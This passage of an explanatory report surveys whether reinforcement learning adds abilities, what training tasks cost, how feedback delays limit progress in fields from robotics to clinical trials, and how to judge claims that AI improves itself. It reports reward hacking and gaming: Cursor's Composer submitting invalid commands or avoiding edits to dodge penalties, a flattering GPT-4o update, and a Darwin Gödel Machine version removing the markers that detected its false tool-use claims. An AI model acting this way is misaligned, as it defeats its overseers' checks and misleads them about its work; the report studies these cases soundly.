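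### Whether RL adds abilities

Graded tasks can take a model beyond human text only if they teach it to do things it couldn't already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

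Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They checked that lucky guesses did not explain the result, and found that the original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions added new abilities.

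Making 128 attempts is useful only if there is some way to pick out the right one. A person asking for medical advice can't do that, so to them a model that is right every time is plainly more capable than one that is right once in a hundred. But Yue's test is a reasonable way to check whether a model can exceed its training text.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) strengthened the case by nearly matching RL without any training. Its method samples answers from the original model, favouring those to which the model assigns the highest overall probability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that this worked on easier problems but gave no consistent improvement on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised their model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%.

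They then let the original model write the solutions but substituted the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35%. So the original model could write almost all of a good solution but often chose the wrong token at a few important points. RL had taught it which tokens to choose there, which is more than Yue's account suggests but less than a new body of knowledge.

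In other experiments, RL more clearly added to what a model could do. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in a planning task it rarely solved. RL raised the share of puzzles it solved at least once from 34% to 51%, although the same measure fell on most mathematics tests. In Shen's chess experiments, RL mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before. It also reinforced some wrong moves. *KARL* (2026) reports that an information-searching agent scored higher with two attempts after RL than with 16 before.

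These results are compatible. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL adds real ability when pretraining has covered a task only lightly and the practice problems are just within the model's reach. Most of Yue's tests used school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily. For tasks far out of reach, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a model trained only on outcomes may need exponentially many grades to improve much on its starting point.

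A model can therefore improve well beyond its starting level if it always has a next task that it sometimes solves. In chess, stronger opponents appear automatically, but in other fields someone has to create each new task, so the supply of good tasks can limit how fast the model improves.

### Who builds the tasks and what they cost

Barber and Denain found that several kinds of company build RL environments. Specialised start-ups make imitation websites, spreadsheets and code repositories. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge also sell environments, mainly because they can staff a project quickly. AI developers are moving more of the work in-house, and software companies can help build environments around their own products.

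A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task occasionally reaches $20,000. The simulated workplace costs extra. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, puts a copy of an ordinary website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

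Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. At the usual prices, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computation in 2026. Developers also generate data themselves, and Transformer reported some guesses that this uses around 20% of their computation.

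Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for each task because training on it is expensive. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50, so 320 attempts at a task cost $480. Mechanize expected this to rise fivefold within a year, to about $2,400. Training on 5 million tasks would then cost $12 billion in compute. Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it benefits if customers accept this argument, but the arithmetic does show why buying millions of cheap tasks is poor value.

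Money doesn't remove the need for expert time. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, and that the bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs described a shortage of experts, but he and the founder probably have different work in mind. Far more people can write a task about filing expenses than are very good at hiding malicious instructions in the material an AI reads. Recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use as they are, according to Transformer.

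Task quality matters because RL rewards models for exploiting mistakes in the grader. A model may look up the solution or, in a badly built coding task, find the corrected program in later entries of the version history. Interviewees named resistance to such tricks as the most important feature of an environment, and one said it takes many rounds of testing to achieve.

The fast scenario assumes that AI will soon build most environments itself. *ReSyn* (2026), an early attempt, automatically generates reasoning problems and programs that check the answers. This is easiest for puzzles with exact rules. An environment for office work also has to resemble a real office, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many AI-built copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Anyone forecasting rapid progress through RL should therefore explain who or what will check the new tasks once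 they are too hard for the available experts.

### How far mathematics has gone

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, gives mathematics one of the most reliable verifiers outside games. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a wrong proof essentially can't pass, however persuasive it looks.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. The same model had produced the result that OpenAI claimed a month earlier on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues describe that result as a proof that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The new manuscripts include work on the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, both central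 topics in pure mathematics.

The manuscripts deserve different amounts of confidence:

- **Results with a complete Lean proof.** The logic is almost certainly sound. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript says in English, and to judge whether the result is new or interesting.
- **Results without one.** OpenAI itself says these could contain errors, according to The Next Web. They are claims until specialists have read them, which can take months for a long proof.

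Many of the manuscripts belong to the first group, but 722 is not the number of proven theorems. Still, if a substantial number of the checked results are new, they counter the strongest version of the argument that models can only repeat what people have written. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the model, so readers can't tell from the release how much RL contributed.

In a smaller public experiment with a cleaner before-and-after comparison, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets its specification. The average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.539 on unseen tasks but reached 0.752 on the training tasks, so some of what the model learned did not carry over even to other tasks of the same kind.

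### Whether the skill carries over to other work

A one-year forecast depends on whether skills learned on automatically graded tasks transfer to other work, because most professional work has no automatic checker like Lean. The evidence so far is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training helped it with coding but not with everything else.

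Their explanation is that RL makes a model favour whatever strategies worked during training. The model then improves on other tasks that need those strategies and gets worse on tasks that need strategies the training suppressed. If this is right, more training on mathematics won't reliably produce better legal advice, and a developer would need to test each field to see whether the model had improved.

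RL seems to damage a model's existing skills less than training on worked solutions does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models kept their scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics after RL, but their scores fell after training on worked solutions. However, keeping an old skill is much weaker evidence of transfer than gaining a new one. OpenAI's o3 is a better example. It became good at zooming in on photographs and reasoning about details to work out where they were taken, which, according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do. But a photograph's location is still a checkable fact, and OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had improved most in fields with checkable answers.

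Ord suspects that RL produces narrower abilities than pretraining did. Pretraining on web text taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had chosen, while RL teaches mainly the subjects that developers pick. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Language models start with much broader knowledge than those systems did, so the comparison may be too pessimistic. If he is right, though, a high score in a heavily trained field is weaker evidence of ability in untested fields than it used to be.

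Developers can also try to grade the uncheckable work directly. An expert writes a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain, and another model scores each attempt against it. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) used a rubric to reward models for requesting the patient information that matters and to penalise needless requests. Two training methods raised a Llama model's score for gathering information. With one method, the model made about five fewer requests per case, and with the other it made about two more. The scores don't show which approach would be better for patients.

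Errors in the grader also do the most harm on hard tasks. Suppose a grader accepts every good answer and 10% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, 91% of the rewarded answers are good. If only 5% of its answers are good, that share drops to 34%, and training mostly reinforces bad answers that look convincing. A grader that works well for routine office tasks may therefore be useless for hard tasks such as expert judgement, where a model would have to learn something new.

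*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* offers a partial remedy, a method that penalises a correct guess if the evidence gathered so far didn't justify it. The method took 74 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for an alternative that made about 12,600 calls to a judge model. But the researchers could calculate exactly what the model should have believed at each step, which is possible only when the designer has specified the whole problem in advance. Nobody can calculate that for a treatment plan or a research programme, where the only trustworthy grade comes from carrying out the plan and waiting for the result.

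## Timing feedback from the physical and social world

Feedback latency, the wait between an action and its result, varies enormously between fields. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a year, it can collect a huge number of fast results, a few that take months, and none that take years.

### Four questions to ask of any field

Four questions give a rough idea of how much real-world feedback will slow progress in a field:

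1. How long does one result take to arrive?
2. What does a trial cost, including staff, broken equipment and harm to people?
3. How many trials can run at the same time?
4. How well can a simulator stand in for the real thing?

The time feedback takes to arrive limits how often a learner can try something, see what happened and adjust. If each result takes three months, the learner can complete only four rounds a year, however much money the developer has. The cost of trials and the number run in parallel determine how much the learner gains from each round, and a good simulator can replace some rounds.

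### The ceiling on faster research

Suppose a research cycle takes a year, and a share f of it goes on waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive or customers to decide. AI makes everything else s times faster. The waiting still takes f and the rest now takes (1 − f)/s, so the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of:

1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run on more processors. If f is 0.3, thinking ten times faster shortens the cycle to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 years, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten it to 0.3 years, a speed-up of 3.3 times.

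| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A forecast of ten years' research in one year implies a tenfold speed-up. Even if thinking took no time, this would be possible only if waiting for feedback took up no more than 10% of the original research cycle.

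The formula's main weakness is that it treats waiting time as fixed. If f is 0.3 and AI makes thinking ten times faster, also halving the waiting time raises the speed-up from 2.7 to 4.5, which is more than infinitely fast thinking could achieve alone.

Running fewer experiments can shorten the wait for results, and Genewein and colleagues expect more capable AI to do this by starting from better hypotheses. Running more experiments at once can also shorten the wait. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 64 doses that works, and each test takes a month. Testing one dose at a time and halving the range each time takes six tests and six months. Testing seven evenly spaced doses at once narrows the range to an eighth, so the laboratory finishes in two months with 14 tests. It could also test 63 doses together and finish in one month. Spending more money could not shorten this further,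 because each test takes a month.

Researchers can also work on other projects while they wait for an experiment to finish. This gives them more results per year, but it doesn't shorten a series of experiments in which each one depends on the last.

### Driverless cars

How many miles must a driverless car cover to show that it is as safe as a person? For the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out a minimum in 2016. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles without a death must be at least:

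n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, developers would have to test them for 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

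The fleet has since grown much larger. Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

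However, those miles included three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), though the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. These deaths still count in the comparison because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of blame. With three deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 710 million miles, which Waymo would reach in the second half of 2028 if no further deaths occurred. This requirement is somewhat too strict because it assigns each death entirely to Waymo, even when several other cars were involved, while the national rate spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle on the road.

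Researchers can get an answer much sooner by measuring a more common outcome. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, about a week of driving for Waymo's fleet. Waymo's cars do sometimes injure people, so the real comparison needs more miles, but the company has already driven more than enough. By its own figures, it had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries where human drivers would have had about 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

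These results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove, so a good record on city streets does not show whether they are ready for roadworks on a freeway. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its main cities get little snow. In November 2026, California regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

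Simulation is the obvious way to get more miles. Waymo (2026) has introduced a simulator that can start from a real event and generate what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect if the scene unfolded differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles and explains that the simulated traffic has to react to the car. A replay of recorded traffic doesn't show how the driver behind would respond if the car braked suddenly.

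Yet the company says that nothing can replace driving without a person in the car, because this exposes situations that a simulation might not capture. Waabi, a competitor, claims a "realism score" of 99.7%, which measures how closely its system's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). But fatal crashes are so rare that a simulator could be right 99.7% of the time and still get most of those crashes wrong.

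The mileage problem slowed progress but didn't block it, since a large enough fleet can collect in months the miles that would take a small one decades. But Waymo could put that many cars on the road only after years of work with a few. Whether AI can speed up other fields by running thousands of trials at once may likewise depend on whether the first version is safe and useful enough for people to allow them.

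### Robotics

People had already written most of the text used to train language models, but someone has to operate a robot to record training data from it. For DROID, a public dataset from 2024, 50 people in North America, Asia and Europe spent a year recording 350 hours of robot arms at work. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its first general model that year on about 10,000 hours. In November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, claimed to have 270,000 hours and to be adding 10,000 a week.

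A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1.8 billion hours to read the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training set, about 6,700 times the length of Generalist's recordings. At 10,000 hours a week, robots would take about 3,500 years to record that many hours, and still about 11 years if the pace doubled every year.

This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. An hour of video and joint movements contains much more information than an hour of reading, even if much of it is repetitive. Robots also don't have to start from nothing. Many developers build robot controllers on models already trained on images and text, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Such a controller can already recognize a cup and has to learn how to pick one up.

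Practice on real robots is also slow. In 2018 Google researchers trained robot arms on 580,000 real grasps, which took seven robots several months. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Someone has to put the objects back after a robot drops them. Luo and colleagues add that grippers wear out, sensors drift out of alignment, and restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't repair a broken object. A faulty sensor can record a failed grasp as a success, so training reinforces the mistake.

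Simulators help most where the physics is simple enough to model. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The developers varied the simulated friction, sizes and weights so that the real hand would be just one more variation. The hand still solved the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time. Soft cloth, liquids and tangled cables are harder to simulate than a rigid cube.

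Robots have recently begun to learn on the job. Physical Intelligence's RECAP method, published in November 2025, trains a robot on demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections from people who take over when it makes a mistake. The company reports that the method more than doubled the robot's working speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These are the company's own results on a few chosen tasks, but they show that a deployed robot can produce useful training data.

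It is less clear that robots can keep improving without people. Luo and colleagues report that adding data that robots collected on their own often brings modest gains that level off, and sometimes makes performance worse. A robot that mostly repeats grasps it has already mastered learns little from many hours of data.

A million robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record more than Qwen3's 1.8 billion hours in one year. But customers won't buy a million general-purpose robots until the robots are good enough, so developers must first reach that standard with much less data, as Waymo did, and then build the machines.

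### Automated laboratories and clinical trials

Some experiments already run much faster than they did with people, because a laboratory robot can work all night. In 2020 Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, using earlier results to choose each batch, and found a mixture six times as active as the ones it started with.

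Faster experiments are useful only if their results are reliable. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that an automated laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The following year, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had analyzed the measurements incorrectly. Experienced chemists were still needed to check what the laboratory had quickly produced.

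An AI system can run many experiments at once and still have few chances to learn from the results. In early 2026, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing proteins outside living cells, and the companies reported a 40% reduction in cost. But the tests ran in only six rounds, so the model could change its approach just five times in response to results.

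Models can also replace some experiments by learning from old ones. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes to hours, while laboratory methods can take months or years. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined and shared over about five decades. Few other fields have such a large, carefully checked record of past experiments.

Medicine is much harder to speed up, because trials have to wait for drugs to act in the human body. Wong, Siah and Lo estimated in 2019 that the median clinical trial lasts 1.6 years in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 2.9 years in phase 2 and 3.8 years in phase 3. A drug that goes through all three in turn spends about eight years in trials. They also estimated that about 14% of drugs that enter phase 1, or about one in seven, eventually win approval.

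AI could greatly reduce that waste by choosing better drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the historical average. Only about 40% had passed phase 2, which is close to the average, though the phase 2 sample was small. If half of all drugs that entered trials succeeded, companies would need to test only two for each approval instead of seven. But each successful drug would still take about eight years to get through trials.

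Covid-19 shows how quickly vaccine development can go under pressure. Moderna finished designing its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it 342 days after the genome's publication. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have arrived two days sooner. But the two-day design depended on years of earlier research, which better AI might have shortened.

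The Covid-19 vaccine trials were fast because they were very large and the disease was spreading quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people in their main trial and had an efficacy result, based on 170 cases, in under four months. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia cannot produce a result that quickly, however many people enroll. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a protein in the blood, but they first have to establish that it predicts who will become ill.

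### Software with live users

Software companies get real-world feedback faster than almost anyone else. Cursor, for example, makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts their actions into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. Each round takes about five hours, so the company could complete more than 1,700 a year.

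The method lets Cursor train on the reactions of live users instead of simulating them. A developer can copy a programmer's computer very accurately, but simulating the person using it is much harder. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The company itself calls these gains small, but they came from reactions that a puzzle or a test suite would not have captured.

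Composer also found ways to cheat. The training system originally ignored attempts with an invalid command, so Composer learned to give one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Quick reactions can also reward the wrong thing when nobody is being tricked. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had approved of answers that were not good for them, and the model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Similarly, a programmer may accept an edit within a minute and discover a year later that it made the program hard to maintain.

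Feedback will also slow down as tasks get longer. Cursor's users currently respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future versions to work alone for several hours. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. A model that spent a month on each project would get at most 12 judgements a year from each user, although a company with a million users could collect many at once.

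### The embodied bottleneck and the abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe two related obstacles that could keep AI near human level. One, the abstraction barrier, is the hypothesis that a system trained mainly on human writing can only combine concepts that people have already formed. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, argues that computation alone can't discover a fundamentally new concept, because doing so requires an agent with experience of the physical world to connect it with symbols.

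In the report, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If they are right, high benchmark scores may show only that models have mastered what people already know.

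Nobody has trained a model only on text from before Newton to see whether it could reach general relativity, and far too little of that text survives to try. It would also be an unfair test of a single system, since no person raised on those books could have reached general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries and many intermediate discoveries to get there. A better test would be to give a model the physics of 1905 and ask it for the next step.

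There is also evidence against the claim that computation can't produce new concepts at all. AlphaZero trained only by playing against itself, and in 2023 Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from it that did not appear in human games. Four chess grandmasters who studied these patterns got better at solving similar positions. This does not show that a model could form new concepts from raw laboratory measurements, where it would have no perfect simulation to test its ideas in.

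The embodied bottleneck arises because an AI system must test its new ideas against reality, and faster computers can't remove the time this takes. Chemical reactions have their own rates, heavy objects take time to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism accurately enough to skip the experiment. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this could limit the growth of intelligence to the speed of experimental science.

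Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 without running new experiments, and it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. But they had to wait until the solar eclipse of 1919 to test its prediction of how much the sun bends starlight. An AI might find many such theories in existing data. It could check some of them against old measurements immediately, but others would have to wait for new observations.

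The most important objection for a forecast is that AI research involves relatively little physical waiting. Its experiments are mostly training runs, which finish sooner with more computation. Genewein and colleagues say that even digital researchers will have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments, but these waits are much shorter than a clinical trial. Better chips do require physical waiting, because factories have to make them.

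The embodied bottleneck is therefore a weak argument against AI becoming superhuman at AI research within a year. It is a much stronger argument against reaching ASI in the same year, because ASI must also surpass experts in medicine and engineering, where even a highly intelligent system has to wait for results.

### Skills whose results take years

Running a company is an extreme case of slow feedback. About half of new American businesses survive for five years, so whether a company survives gives about one bit of information after five years of decisions. Luck, competitors and the economy also affect the outcome. If an AI manager could raise the survival rate from 50% to 60%, a developer would need to let it run about 150 companies for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

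Developers can use earlier signs of success, such as monthly sales or the number of customers who return. These arrive quickly but can be misleading. A manager can raise this year's profit by cancelling the research that would have produced next year's product, and a model trained on annual profit would learn to do the same.

A model can also study decades of company records without waiting, but the records leave out much of what the managers knew. If a manager raised prices because she had heard that a competitor was about to close, a model that copies her decision without that information may lose customers. Genewein and colleagues list this as one possible obstacle to the current approach, because data about other people's actions is not enough to learn good decision-making.

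Human executives don't get much of this feedback either. A 55-year-old chief executive may have seen only five or six major strategies through. Most of what she knows comes from shorter tasks, colleagues and other companies' mistakes, and an AI could learn from all of these faster than she did. Slow results are therefore a weak reason to think AI can't match a good executive, but a better reason to doubt any claim, made within a year, that it has become far better than all of them.

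### Learning after deployment

When a result arrives late, an employee usually remembers the decision that led to it. Continual learning would let a model do the same by building skill from its own work after release. Genewein and colleagues think researchers may achieve continual learning without abandoning today's methods.

The main technical difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on a new task can overwrite parameters it needed for an old one. Developers commonly protect against this by mixing stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training, which takes more computation and requires them to keep the old data.

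A simpler method leaves the parameters unchanged and has the model write notes about what it has learned, then read them before the next task. Some researchers already count this as continual learning, according to Genewein and colleagues. It works well for facts and procedures, such as a client's preference for short memos. It is much less certain that notes can teach a model to recognise which clause in a contract will cause trouble, which a lawyer learns gradually from many cases.

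Researchers have also tried letting a model decide how to update itself. In 2025 Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study material from a new passage and then train on that material. Without seeing the passages again, the model answered 47.0% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passages alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

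Cursor's method avoids some of these problems because the company controls each update and tests it before release. But it improves a single shared model and does not teach a copy how one customer's business works. The company says it is exploring versions for individual organisations.

If developers solve continual learning, copies of a model could pool what they learn. A million copies working for one day would collect about 2,700 years of experience. This would help a lot with rare problems, since some copy would encounter each of them almost immediately. But after that day, no copy would have seen any result that takes longer than a day to appear.

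## Sorting claims that AI is improving itself

AI developers now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures measure very different things, so they aren't necessarily proof that recursive self-improvement has begun. The usual term, "AI R&D automation", is too broad to distinguish them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 expert workshop, applies it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, from a programmer's autocomplete to a laboratory with no human staff.

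From weakest to strongest, the main claims are:

1. AI writes a share of the code.
2. AI achieves a large speed-up on a set optimisation task.
3. AI leads a share of the research work.
4. AI completes a research project alone.
5. AI makes overall progress faster.

Only the fifth claim directly affects the dates in a forecast. It can be true even if the fourth is false, because AI could make human researchers much faster without finishing a project alone. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed this possibility, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

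### Writing a share of the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts the lines its records attribute to Claude. The figure is probably a little low, because the records have gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

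Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to work out from the share of code written by AI how much faster the work gets done. Suppose an engineer spends a quarter of her week writing code and the rest on design, testing and meetings. If AI wrote all her code instantly, she would get only a third more done.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably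 never have assigned anyone to make them.

More code also means more to check, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every change as well. It tested this reviewer on old code and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

### Speeding up a set task

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

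The 52 describes how fast the finished code runs, so it doesn't mean that Claude works 52 times as fast as a person. It also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up and recommends using it only to compare models with each other and with a skilled person. The comparison shows that Claude has become much better at this kind of work, but the task has a clear goal and an exact measure of success, which much of research lacks.

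### What a 52-fold gain does to a research programme

A hypothetical research programme takes 52 weeks. The researchers spend 12 weeks choosing questions and interpreting results, 14 writing code, 3 making it run faster, 18 waiting for training runs, and 5 reviewing and writing up their work. The table adds one improvement at a time, but its last row replaces the 10% saving on training runs with a 52-fold saving.

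| Improvement | Length of programme | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers optimise code 52 times faster | 49.1 weeks | 1.06 |
| Training runs also take 10% less time | 47.3 weeks | 1.10 |
| Researchers also write code 8 times faster | 35.0 weeks | 1.49 |
| Training runs become 52 times faster | 19.2 weeks | 2.7 |

The first row is generous, because Anthropic's test doesn't measure how quickly anyone works. The 10% saving in the second row is more realistic than a 52-fold one, because engineers have usually already optimised a company's main training code. Even in the last row, the programme takes 19 weeks, 17 of which go on judgement, review and writing.

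The figures in weeks are invented, and a real team would probably use faster training runs to do more experiments instead of finishing early. AI may also shorten the 17 weeks, but a claim that it does needs evidence about judgement and review, which a coding test can't provide.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows how a large gain on one part of a process can become a much smaller gain overall. A person supplies a program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The scoring method and the Gemini models stay fixed during a run.

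AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That piece must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved. Another program AlphaEvolve wrote, which assigns jobs to computers, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is valuable at Google's scale, but it is a one-time improvement.

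AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. On a set of more than 50 mathematics problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. DeepMind described AlphaEvolve's contribution to its own successors as moderate so far, and said each round of improvement takes months.

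In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, the software around the model that manages its tools and attempts. The system tests each new version on coding problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. After 80 rounds, its score on part of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The underlying model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing which version to build on stayed the same.

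The researchers also ran a version in which the agent making the changes never improved. Its gains tapered off sooner, so the Darwin Gödel Machine did benefit somewhat from becoming better at improving itself. But it finished at about the level of the best hand-designed open-source agents, and a run cost about $22,000. The experiment doesn't show how much further a better harness could take the same model. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the agent for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false claims.

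Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside score "bounded", and reserve "open-ended" for systems that also change the standard or the method of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that most of these self-improvement loops level off quickly, some within a few rounds, and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on human-made benchmarks and scoring rules. Their explanation, that models lack a complete enough description of themselves, is speculative. A simpler explanation is that a loop runs out of easy gains when only part of the system can change. Neither paper can establish what happens inside the leading companies, because those companies choose what to publish.

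### Leading a share of the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

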